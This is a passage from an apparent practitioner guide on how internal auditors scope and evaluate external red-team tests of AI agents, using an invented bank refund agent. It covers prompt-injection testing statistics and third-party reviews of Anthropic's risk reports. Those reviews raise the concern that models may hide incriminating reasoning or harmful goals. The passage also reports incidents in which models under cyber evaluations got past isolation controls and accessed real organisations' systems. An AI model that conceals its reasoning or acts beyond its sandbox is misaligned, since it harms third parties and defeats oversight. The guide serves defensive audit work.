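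On some crucial points, though, METR depended on what Anthropic told it. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

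METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what employees knew. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR approach other staff, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power the company had added between models. METR also had only Anthropic's statement that no whistleblower had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage.

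METR agreed that the risk was very low. A chief audit executive at Anthropic could rely partly on METR's work. She could fully accept its finding that the public report marked its redactions accurately, because METR had compared that report with the fuller version. She could also use its criticisms of the reasoning, which she can check against the report. But she should not treat the facts about training as verified, since one answer changed under questioning and METR could not check some of the others. Because she works inside the company, she could examine the training records herself and choose which employees to interview.

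A bank that uses Claude can conclude much less from the review, because METR did not examine whether the model leaks customer data.

### Later reviews in 2026

In March 2026 METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, this time about Opus 4.6, but found several supporting claims weak. It was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would catch a model that was hiding harmful goals, partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

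Anthropic's main evidence on how much Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three people said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that none of the 16 believed it. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. In May, METR (2026) reported that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had miscounted the missing answer as a no. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-ups and learned of the error from Anthropic. An internal auditor with the original answers could have found it by counting them.

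In the May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For instance, the lowest probability that employees could choose in the survey was "less than 50%", which is far from "very low". METR relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the model's months in public use. Anthropic could veto publication of both the March and May reviews. METR disclosed this and said it aims to limit companies to redacting secrets in future.

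METR had more freedom in a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), it thanked the companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. The companies still had approval over which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own summary.

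From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to depend on its judgement far more than is ideal, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary. A chief audit executive at Anthropic should not have to depend on it that much, because she can ask to read the redacted evidence and record what she saw before she relies on METR's conclusion.

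## Writing the test scope and keeping control of it

The test scope limits what testers can find, and therefore what an auditor can conclude from the test. Internal audit can control the scope without carrying out any attacks itself, provided the chief audit executive knows what she wants to tell the board and checks whether the planned tests could support it. Her authority over the scope depends on who hired the testers.

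### What the audit standards require

When internal audit hires the testers for one of its own audits, the tests are part of that audit, so the IIA's standards apply to them. Under Standard 13.3, the auditors must write down the audit's objectives and a scope sufficient to achieve them. If the objective is to tell the board whether a customer can trick an agent into paying a refund, the scope has to include the function that pays refunds. The IIA's *Engagement Planning* (2026), a guide to applying the standard, recommends checking each objective separately against the scope.

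The chief audit executive must approve the objectives, the scope and any later changes. The auditors must be free to change the scope when their work shows they need to. If testers discover in the second week that the agent opens attachments, they can ask to add attachments to the scope. The chief audit executive then decides whether to pay for more days or drop something else, and records why.

Standard 13.6 requires a work programme, which turns the scope into tasks. It lists the criteria for judging each objective, the methods and tools, and the person who will do each task. The chief audit executive must approve it before work starts. Hired specialists will usually have to draft the technical parts, but an auditor who couldn't carry out the attacks can still check that every objective has a task and every task has a pass mark. If the testers will try only a sample of the possible attacks,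 the programme should explain how they will choose the sample and whether the result applies to the attacks they leave out.

Under Standard 12.3, the chief audit executive is responsible for supervising the work even when an outside firm does it. She may delegate the supervision to someone qualified, but she remains responsible and must keep evidence that it took place. At a bank without AI specialists, she could pay an experienced tester from a second firm to spend a few hours a week reading the first firm's logs. If the supervisor and the testers disagree about how serious a weakness is, the IIA suggests that the working papers can record both views.

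Managers sometimes withhold logs, keep the refund function switched off, or insist that testing end before a launch date. Auditors call such a restriction a scope limitation if it stops them from doing the work they planned. Shortages within internal audit also count, such as having nobody who can follow the testers' methods. The auditors must first try to resolve the problem with management, and if they fail, the chief audit executive must take it to the board. In its guide, the IIA advises pausing the affected work in the meantime and documenting management's response. It also tells auditors to consider whether a request to leave something out or shorten the audit is itself a scope limitation. A product manager may have a good reason to postpone the refund tests, but the auditor should still record the request.

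If the second line or the agent's builders hire the testers, Standard 13.3 gives the chief audit executive no authority over the contract. She can still ask to see the draft scope before anyone signs it, and say in writing which conclusions she couldn't draw from the test. Managers who ignore her reply will know that she can't rely on the result. She can also audit how they chose what to test. She sets the scope of that audit, and if managers try to narrow it, she can take the matter to the board.

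### What to put in the scope document

A scope document can be short, but each entry has to be specific enough to check later. The table shows one for the invented bank's 35-day external test of instructions hidden in emails. All its details and figures are invented.

| Item | The invented bank's entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether an email can make the agent pay a refund that the customer isn't owed | Nobody can judge whether the other entries are sufficient |
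| Version | The supplier's exact model version, and the bank's instructions to the agent as of 1 March | The board hears about an agent that customers no longer use |
| Tools and data | Email, attachments, the refund function and realistic test accounts | The attack can't succeed because a function is missing |
| Safeguards | Email filter on for 25 days and off for 10 | Readers can't tell whether the model or the filter stopped an attack |
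| Attackers | A fraudster with no technical training, and a skilled attacker with a month to prepare | Only beginners' attacks fail, but the report reads as if all attacks did |
| Languages and inputs | English, Polish and Urdu, in plain text, PDFs and images | A filter that works only on English text passes |
| Access | Email, chat, the agent's instructions and its logs | Testers spend their days guessing what the bank could have told them |
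| Effort | 35 tester-days and at least 5,000 emails | A short test passes for a thorough one |
| Success | The agent issues any refund that breaks the bank's refund policy | The bank and the testers argue afterwards about what counted |
| Stopping rule | Continue to the end after a success, but halt at once if a message reaches a real customer | Testers stop at the first weakness, or carry on while doing harm |
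| Urgent findings | Call the duty manager and internal audit within two hours of a successful refund | Criminals use the weakness while the testers are still writing their report |
| Exclusions | Phone calls, because the agent doesn't take them yet, and the supplier's servers, because the contract forbids attacks on them | Directors assume that the testers covered everything |

The objective depends on why the organisation wants external testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three reasons: to confirm a developer's own results, to add an independent method, and to supply expertise the developer lacks. Testers who are confirming the second line's results need its test cases and scoring rules. If the organisation hires them for expertise it doesn't have, giving them those test cases may lead them to repeat the second line's mistakes.

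The version entry should cover the supplier's model and the bank's own instructions to the agent, which developers call the system prompt. It can also include an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include explicit validity conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The bank could agree before the test that the result lapses if the supplier replaces the model or anyone connects a new tool to the agent. Agreement is harder to reach after a change, when a manager may want to treat the change as minor.

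Testers often switch safeguards off to measure what a model could do if the safeguards failed. Such a test may exaggerate the current danger to customers. Testing with the filter on shows the bank how the whole agent performs, but not what would happen if an attacker got past the filter. Both results are useful if the report presents them separately.

#### Levels of access

Testers usually distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, they send messages and read the replies, as a customer would. That can be enough to prove a weakness exists, but when an attack fails, they can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked the message or the refund function wasn't working.

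Grey-box access lets external testers see some of the system's workings, such as the system prompt or the logs, or try a version with the filters off. They can then find out which safeguard stopped an attack and aim the next attack at that safeguard. This partly makes up for the testers having less time than real attackers, who may have months to experiment.

With white-box access, testers can examine the model's weights and internal activity, which may help them find abilities or aims that don't show in its replies. A bank that uses a model through a supplier's API can rarely give testers this access. To answer some questions, testers need access to people and records instead of the model. Brundage and colleagues include governance records, staff interviews and information on how a developer uses its computing power among these sources.

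External testers need enough time as well as access. The testing firm Irregular reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its evaluations of unreleased models usually involve at least thousands of simulations and are typically turned around in 48 to 72 hours. Software can run thousands of attacks in that time, but people have little chance to follow up an odd reply. A scope document should therefore state both the number of attempts and the number of days people will spend on them.

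#### Success and stopping

Testers and managers can disagree about what counts as a successful attack. If the agent promises a refund but doesn't pay it, the testers may call this a success and the managers may call it a harmless mistake. The bank should settle such cases before testing starts, because managers who already know the results will prefer the definition that makes the agent look better.

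The stopping rule affects the reported attack success rate as well as the cost. If 3% of attacks on a hypothetical agent succeed, testers who always stop at their first success and divide one by the number of attempts will report a rate of about 11% on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high figure. If they complete a fixed number of attempts instead, their average will be the correct 3%. Stopping early also leaves other weaknesses undiscovered.

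#### Exclusions

The IIA doesn't require auditors to list what they left out, but its guide advises them to strongly consider doing so and giving the reasons. For AI tests, the chief audit executive should insist on both, because the right response depends on the reason, which a director can't learn from "out of scope" alone. If the contract forbids attacks on the supplier's servers, the bank can ask the supplier for its own test results. If the testers left out Urdu because nobody on the team could read it, the bank can hire someone who can.

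### How one omission can undo a conclusion

Suppose the invented bank's testers receive the supplier's bare model through an API, because setting up a copy of the whole agent would take two weeks. They ask the model 1,000 times, in many different ways, to help with refund fraud, and it refuses every time. Their report accurately records no successes in 1,000 attempts (these figures are also invented). A manager then tells the board that the agent resists refund fraud.

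The test does not support that conclusion. In the attack the bank fears, the agent reads an email, mistakes hidden text for an instruction and uses its refund function. The bare model had no inbox and no refund function, so this attack could not have succeeded in the test however vulnerable the agent was, even with another 10,000 attempts. If the bare model had agreed to help with fraud, the board would still have learned little about the agent, because the bank's payment limits might have blocked the refund.

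This omission is common. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that most testing concentrates on models and neglects the larger systems in which people use them, and they note that most testing is in English. Brundage and colleagues call the underlying mistake, judging a whole system or company from one part of it, an abstraction error. Connecting the tools only partly corrects this mistake, because a test of the complete agent still won't show whether the night staff would notice a run of false refunds.

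An auditor can catch the omission without any attack skills. Before testing starts, she can ask the testers to send the agent an honest refund request and show her the money arriving in a test account. If the money doesn't arrive, a fraudulent refund would fail too, so the test isn't ready to begin. She can do a similar check for each harm in the objectives. For data leaks, she can confirm that the agent can open the record it is supposed to protect.

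### Who should choose the tests

Clients have good reasons to set the scope themselves. A bank knows which functions move money, which mistakes would break the law, and which products it is about to launch. It also pays for the testers' time, and testers who chose their own scope might spend that time on the attacks they do best, or on clever attacks that no criminal would use.

The same knowledge lets managers steer testers away from weaknesses, sometimes unintentionally. In EU finance, a regulator must approve the scope of the most demanding attack tests, but no such authority approves the scope of most AI tests.

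Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, define metrics and criteria, and adjust the scope as problems emerge, instead of only validating tests the company selected. The company would have a structured way to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect audit criteria against gaming, which is harder when the client writes the scope because the agent's builders may then learn exactly which attacks to expect.

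Under the IIA's Standard 13.4, internal auditors must assess whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria, and use those criteria if they have. If the criteria are inadequate, the auditors identify better ones through discussion with the board, senior management or both. An auditor can therefore reject a pass mark of "no more than 5% of attacks succeed" as too lenient for an agent that pays out money. But she may have to discuss the replacement with the managers who chose the original, so she should include the board when a criterion matters this much.

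Developers have kept most of the decisions about test scope. In a 2024 account of its external red teaming, OpenAI described setting the priority areas itself, recruiting experts to match them, and deciding which versions of a model they would see. Testers used early versions without safeguards to find out what a model could do, and later versions with safeguards to find the remaining gaps. This is a sensible way to organise specialists who each know one subject, but nobody will look into a danger that OpenAI hasn't thought of unless the testers have time to explore.

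Companies that deploy AI often don't know which tests they need. In the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair worked out what to test in a real application. The organisers concluded that the risks worth testing depend heavily on how an organisation uses the system, and that existing test data seldom fit. They also recommended testing the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. For the invented bank, that would mean checking what the agent extracted from an email before it decided on a refund.

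The pilot supports having testers and deployers choose the test scope together, since the testers needed the deployers' knowledge of their business. But it had no comparison group in which one side chose alone, so it can't show that joint scopes find more weaknesses.

For a public audit of a frontier developer, Brundage and colleagues have the better argument, because outsiders will rely on the result and the developer has much to gain from a narrow scope. A company that hires testers for its own use should set the objectives and legal limits and let the testers choose the attacks. If they disagree about other parts of the scope, such as the number of languages to test, internal audit is a suitable judge because it neither built the system nor earns a fee from testing it.

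### Four ways to limit the client's control

A company can keep control of the test scope and still make it harder for managers to hide weaknesses. Four arrangements help, though nobody appears to have measured how well any of them works on AI tests.

**A minimum scope that testers may exceed.** The company lists what the testers must cover and lets them add to it. At the invented bank, they would have to attack through email but could also try calendar invitations if the agent reads those. The required list prevents the worst omissions, but permission to add to it is worthless if the minimum takes up all the time or if the testers need a manager's help to go further. The company should also separate the questions testers may ask from the systems they may touch. They can investigate any weakness in the agent, but not by attacking the supplier's servers or anyone else's.

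The bank might set aside 7 of the 35 days (an invented figure) for whatever the testers choose to try. This is the best protection against dangers that nobody at the bank has considered. Because it may also produce nothing, this time is easy to cut when the planned work overruns, so the chief audit executive should have to approve any other use of it. The testers should report what they tried, including the attacks that failed.

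Whenever the testers are refused access, time or information, someone records in a log what they requested, who refused it and why. The log takes little effort to keep, and it gives internal audit the evidence it needs if it has to report a scope limitation. Testers who hope for another contract may not ask, however, so an empty log could mean either that the bank granted every request or that the testers held back. The auditor can reduce this doubt by asking each tester privately, at the end, what they would have tested with another two weeks.

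Testers who can speak to the board committee without managers present can report a serious refusal directly to directors. Mascellino notes that under the White House Accord, external auditors report to an independent committee of the board. Directors may not understand why a missing log matters, so the conversation will be more useful if the chief audit executive attends and explains what the refusal prevents her from concluding. She should leave the room if the testers want to complain about internal audit itself.

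For a company with little money, the log and the private conversations are the obvious place to start. Reserved time costs more, but it is the only one of the four options that reliably lets testers look beyond what they were told to test.

### Keeping tests away from other people's systems

A scope document also has to keep the test inside its limits. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had acted against real, unrelated computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, a model tries to break into a simulated network, often with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

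OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, during internal tests, its models had circumvented the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

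Those models didn't have to defeat any barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but machines in Irregular's test environment were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. Anthropic discovered the incidents only in July, though the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

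The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* (2026) a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access, because real attackers use the internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI's model took 2 of the 19 actions. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet.

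A human tester who signs a contract to attack a simulated network knows that the contract doesn't permit attacks on other people's systems. A model under test isn't given the contract, so the testers have to state the contract's limits in the prompt. They also need technical barriers in case the model misinterprets the prompt or doesn't follow it.

Anthropic has since set terms for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the main ones:

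- The test runs without internet access by default, and the tester verifies the isolation before every evaluation.
- Under close human supervision, the model first looks for ways out of the test environment, so that the tester can find any gaps before the real runs.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for routes outside the scope.
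- Every prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and gives the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts that may be wrong.
- A monitor that has the scope watches each run, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside it.

These terms address the known causes well. AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. Monitoring is difficult, however, because a model doing exactly what a cyber test requires looks like an attacker, and according to Irregular, ordinary monitors therefore raise constant false alarms. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor may miss incidents this rare, so it is worth verifying the isolation as well.

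Irregular argues that isolating a model from the internet makes some tests less realistic, and a model that can't download an attacker's usual tools may look less dangerous than it is. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test; previously, they could grant it by default. A company can apply the same rule by recording in the scope document who approved the connection and why. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access, along with its expectations for monitoring, login details and stopping a test.

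The invented bank's test is less dangerous than a cyber evaluation, but its agent can send emails and pay out money. The testers should work on a separate copy of the agent that can't reach real customers or accounts. The auditor shouldn't accept a statement that the copy is isolated, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed that about theirs. She can ask someone to send an email from the copy to an outside address that the bank controls, and record whether it arrives.

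### Contract terms for when something goes wrong

A defect in a testing firm's equipment can affect several clients at once. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about related ones two days later. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays a report that a Meta model had also broken into another company's systems after a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google was the fourth developer affected and the last to disclose. The four announcements came over seven weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

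In their published accounts, Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The Record noted that Irregular didn't give the total number of incidents. A smaller client with no records of its own would have struggled to find out whether any had occurred in its tests.

The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes three contract terms for this situation. The first requires the testing firm to keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, its network access and the safeguards in use. The second requires the firm to notify the client of any serious defect in an environment that the client's tests used, even if it found the defect while working for someone else. The third requires the firm, on request, to check the client's past runs against the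 faulty configuration and report the result.

The second term matters most to a client, because contracts usually require notice only of incidents in the client's own test. The third depends on the first, since a firm can't check records it has deleted. Irregular itself now recommends agreeing in advance how to share evidence such as transcripts. The invented bank's contract should name internal audit as a recipient of the notice, because a fault in the test environment may also mean that a result the chief audit executive has already reported to the board is wrong.

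Liability is harder to settle. A company can authorise attacks only on systems it controls or has permission to test. Its contract with the testers can determine which of them pays, but can't take away an outsider's right to complain. A clause that makes "the party at fault" pay would have been difficult to apply to the Anthropic incidents, where one company wrote the prompt, the other ran the environment, and both could have checked the connection. Assigning each safeguard to a named party is clearer. If the testing firm has to verify the isolation before every run and doesn't, there is much less room to dispute who was at fault.

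The contract should also say who may stop a test, who contacts the people affected, and who pays to repair the damage. Both parties should check that their insurance covers harm caused by an AI model, because Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks. A small testing firm that accepts unlimited liability without insurance may be unable to pay a claim, which would leave the client to deal with it.

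## Judging whether the testing was enough

Testers who start from a good scope document can still do too little to support the conclusions the board will hear. They may run out of time, try a hundred slight rewordings of the same attack, or work almost entirely in English. When their report arrives, the auditor has to compare what they tried with the conclusion she wants to draw.

The IIA's Standard 14.1 requires an internal auditor's information to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. Information is relevant if it fits the audit's objectives and scope. It is reliable if it is factual and current. It is more reliable if the auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, or if other evidence agrees with it. It is sufficient if a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

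The statement "We attacked the agent extensively and found no serious weaknesses" is not sufficient, because it doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. If the auditor can't obtain relevant evidence, she must decide whether to report its absence as a finding. She probably should if the testers have deleted their logs.

### Tracing every risk to a test

The auditor starts from the list of significant risks and looks for a test of each one, because starting from the test report would show her only the risks that somebody had thought to test. For each risk, she records which version and settings the testers used, what they found, and what nobody tried. The table shows these records for the invented bank, and all its results are invented.

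| Risk | What was tested | Result | Never tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in emails | Agent of 1 March, refunds switched on | 11 weaknesses | Calendar invitations |
| Leaks of other customers' data | Agent of 1 March, fictitious accounts | 8 weaknesses | Joint accounts |
| Unlawful advice | Agent of 1 March, in English | 6 weaknesses | Polish and Urdu |
| Unusual or misspelt input | Agent of 12 February | 4 weaknesses | The current agent |
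| Monitoring and shut-off | Test copy, one weekday night | Someone responded in 14 minutes | Weekends |

To fill the last column, she asks for a list of everything the agent can read and every action it can take, and looks for items that no test covered. This agent can read calendar invitations, for example, but no tester sent one. The table also shows that the second line last tested misspelt messages in February, before the bank rewrote the agent's instructions, so she can't use that result for the current agent.

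A single row can hide further gaps, so she breaks down the most important rows. The external testers sent 5,200 emails, divided as follows (these figures are also invented).

| | Plain text | PDF | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,700 | 800 | 200 |
| Polish | 300 | 140 | 0 |
| Urdu | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The testers could truthfully report that they had covered three languages and three formats, even though they sent 90% of the emails in English and never tried three of the nine combinations. Some of the missing combinations may not be worth testing. Polish text in images probably is, if the agent reads images with separate software and the email filter doesn't check the extracted text. The auditor can ask for more tests of that combination, and she lists the remaining gaps in her report with the reasons for them.

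### How much a clean result can show

None of the 300 plain-text emails in Polish succeeded. Suppose each had the same chance *p* of succeeding, and no email's outcome affected another's. The chance that all *n* emails fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 emails, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, and lower when *p* is higher. The auditor can therefore use about 1% as an upper bound on the true success rate, with 95% confidence.

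She can get the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, because solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For the 60 clean emails in Urdu, the upper bound is 5%, which would be alarming for an agent that pays out money.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a vulnerable system would pass by luck.

| True success rate | Clean result in 250 attempts | In 520 | In 2,100 | In 10,000 |
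|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A test of 520 attempts is therefore good at detecting a weakness that attackers can exploit once in 100 tries, but poor at detecting one they can exploit once in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to developers' published results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that hidden instructions (prompt injections) never succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

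Low success rates matter because attackers can try again. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The bank's clean result in Polish is compatible with a 1% success rate, so a fraudster who sent 100 emails might still have a better-than-even chance of getting a refund. At a 0.1% success rate, he would need about 1,000 emails for the same chance, but a computer can send that many in minutes.

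The formula is only a guide, because real attempts are seldom independent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15, compared with about 3% if the 15 attempts had been independent. For the older Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%, compared with about 7% from the formula. A likely explanation is that some scenarios resist almost every attempt, so trying again there gains little. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

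The number of attempts needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who at first considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator would need 915 attempts without a success to accept that the success rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 92,097 to accept that it is 0.005% rather than 0.01%.

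No practical number of attempts is enough for the rarest harms. Kaur recommends stating this and relying on other kinds of evidence. For example, the invented bank could program its payment system to block any refund over £200 until an employee approves it. An engineer can check that limit directly, and it works even if someone has fooled the agent.

### Why these figures cover only the attacks in the sample

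The upper bound of 1% applies to emails like the 300 that the testers sent. A fraudster doesn't choose his attacks at random from the testers' list, and if he thinks of a different kind, his success rate could be anything. Kaur compared two popular collections of test prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. This comparison covered ordinary use, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can easily check how closely test prompts resemble those.

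Similar attacks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the testers made the 300 Polish emails by writing 12 templates and changing the wording of each 25 times. If one version of a template fails, the others will probably fail too. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300 emails then provide as much evidence as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. The correction is approximate, but it shows why the auditor should ask how many different ideas the testers tried.

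She also has to check what the testers counted. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published account of its old model Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and found that four had produced a worse answer than a standard refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. Readers could work out the share of prompts that had produced a bad answer, but not how often a user would receive a harmful one. In nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

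Attempts by skilled attackers have to be counted differently again. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt, because the messages all follow from the same starting idea. If she fails, dividing 3 by 100 would greatly overstate the evidence that the model can resist attack. For a second independent attempt, the bank would need another expert to start afresh without seeing the first one's notes.

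One such attempt can still be as informative as thousands of fixed prompts, if the expert usually breaks weak systems and seldom breaks strong ones. Suppose the auditor thinks the bank's agent is as likely to be weak as strong, and hires a team that breaks 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones. If the team fails, the chance that the agent is weak falls from 50% to 10%. If she instead hires a team that breaks 90% of weak agents and 85% of strong ones, its failure lowers the chance only to 40%, because a team that breaks most agents of either kind probably failed by chance. The auditor can't distinguish these two teams by attack success rate alone. The success rates in this example are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

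### Estimating what both teams missed

Auditors can estimate the number of undiscovered weaknesses by comparing what two teams found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

In the invented bank's tests, the external testers found 20 distinct weaknesses and the second line found 15. Six were the same, so the two teams found 29 between them. The external testers had found 6 of the second line's 15, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the weaknesses that exist, their 20 imply a total of 50:

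20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two teams would then have missed 21. This simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's correction:

(20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 47

Either figure is rough. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80. The estimate also depends on when the auditor treats two weaknesses as the same. If she decides that two of the six shared weaknesses are each really two different ones, the simple estimate rises from 50 to 75.

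The method assumes that the agent stayed the same while both teams tested it, that neither team's findings influenced the other's, and that every weakness was equally easy for a given team to find. At the bank, the last two assumptions are doubtful:

- **Shared blind spots make the estimate too low.** If neither team has anyone who reads Urdu, 30 weaknesses that appear only in Urdu would add nothing to either list. The true total would be 80, and the formula would still give 50. Easy weaknesses have a similar effect, because both teams find them and the overlap makes their search look more thorough than it was.
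- **Borrowed findings also make it too low.** If the second line learned of some of the six shared weaknesses from the external testers, the overlap doesn't show that it can find such weaknesses itself. The auditor should compare lists that the teams made before they shared results.
- **Separate assignments make it too high.** The second line found 4 of its 15 weaknesses in misspelt messages, which the external testers had no days to test. The teams couldn't have overlapped there. Without those four, the estimate is 20 × 11 / 6, or about 37, against 25 found.

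Software engineers have used this method to decide whether to stop inspecting a document or program. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the data it requires from two inspectors, which are how many defects each found that the other missed and how many both found. But *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, so two teams, counted as one inspector each, are too few. If the individual testers worked separately, the auditor can count each of them as an inspector and compare their lists.

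With more lists, she can also relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sets out four versions of the method, depending on whether some defects are easier to find than others and whether testers differ in skill. It cites a review of the field in which the most effective estimators allowed for one of these differences. None of the four versions can count weaknesses that no tester could have found.

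The auditor can use the estimate to decide whether testing should continue, but she shouldn't tell the board that the agent has 47 weaknesses. If two teams with little in common keep finding different weaknesses, they have probably missed many others.

### Planted weaknesses and discovery curves

Planting weaknesses in a test copy of the agent checks the testers' skill and gives the auditor another estimate of the total number of real weaknesses. An engineer might let the agent open an account it shouldn't, or turn off the email filter for PDFs. Suppose the engineer plants 10 weaknesses and the external testers find 7 of them, along with 20 real ones. If they also found 70% of the real weaknesses, there are about 29 real ones in all.

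Ten is a small sample, however, so the testers' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and the real total anywhere from 21 to 57. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, because the engineer can only plant what someone at the bank has already thought of. If so, the estimate is too low. Whoever plants the weaknesses should keep a sealed list of them, and someone else should confirm afterwards that none reached the live agent.

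A planted weakness is especially useful when a test finds nothing, because it shows whether the testers could have found anything. The equivalent for a dangerous capability is a reference model known to have it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. Without that rate, Kaur argues, nobody can judge how far to trust a clean result.

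An auditor can draw a discovery curve without any preparation by plotting the total number of distinct weaknesses found against the time spent testing. If the external testers found 8 weaknesses in the first 15 days, then 6, 4 and 2 in the next three 15-day blocks, the curve is levelling off. If they found 5 in each block, they were still finding weaknesses at the same pace when the money ran out.

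A flat discovery curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, since the testers may have run out of ideas. In work on software inspections, fitting curves to past discoveries predicted the number of defects less accurately than comparing inspectors' results, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment*.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large competition to attack AI agents. The number of successful attacks on each of 13 models rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, without levelling off. Against several models, it rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had discovered a good strategy and reused it. A client who stopped testing at 3,000 attempts would have missed this increase. Many of the successful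 attacks exploited the same weakness, however, so the results don't show that testers would keep finding new weaknesses indefinitely.

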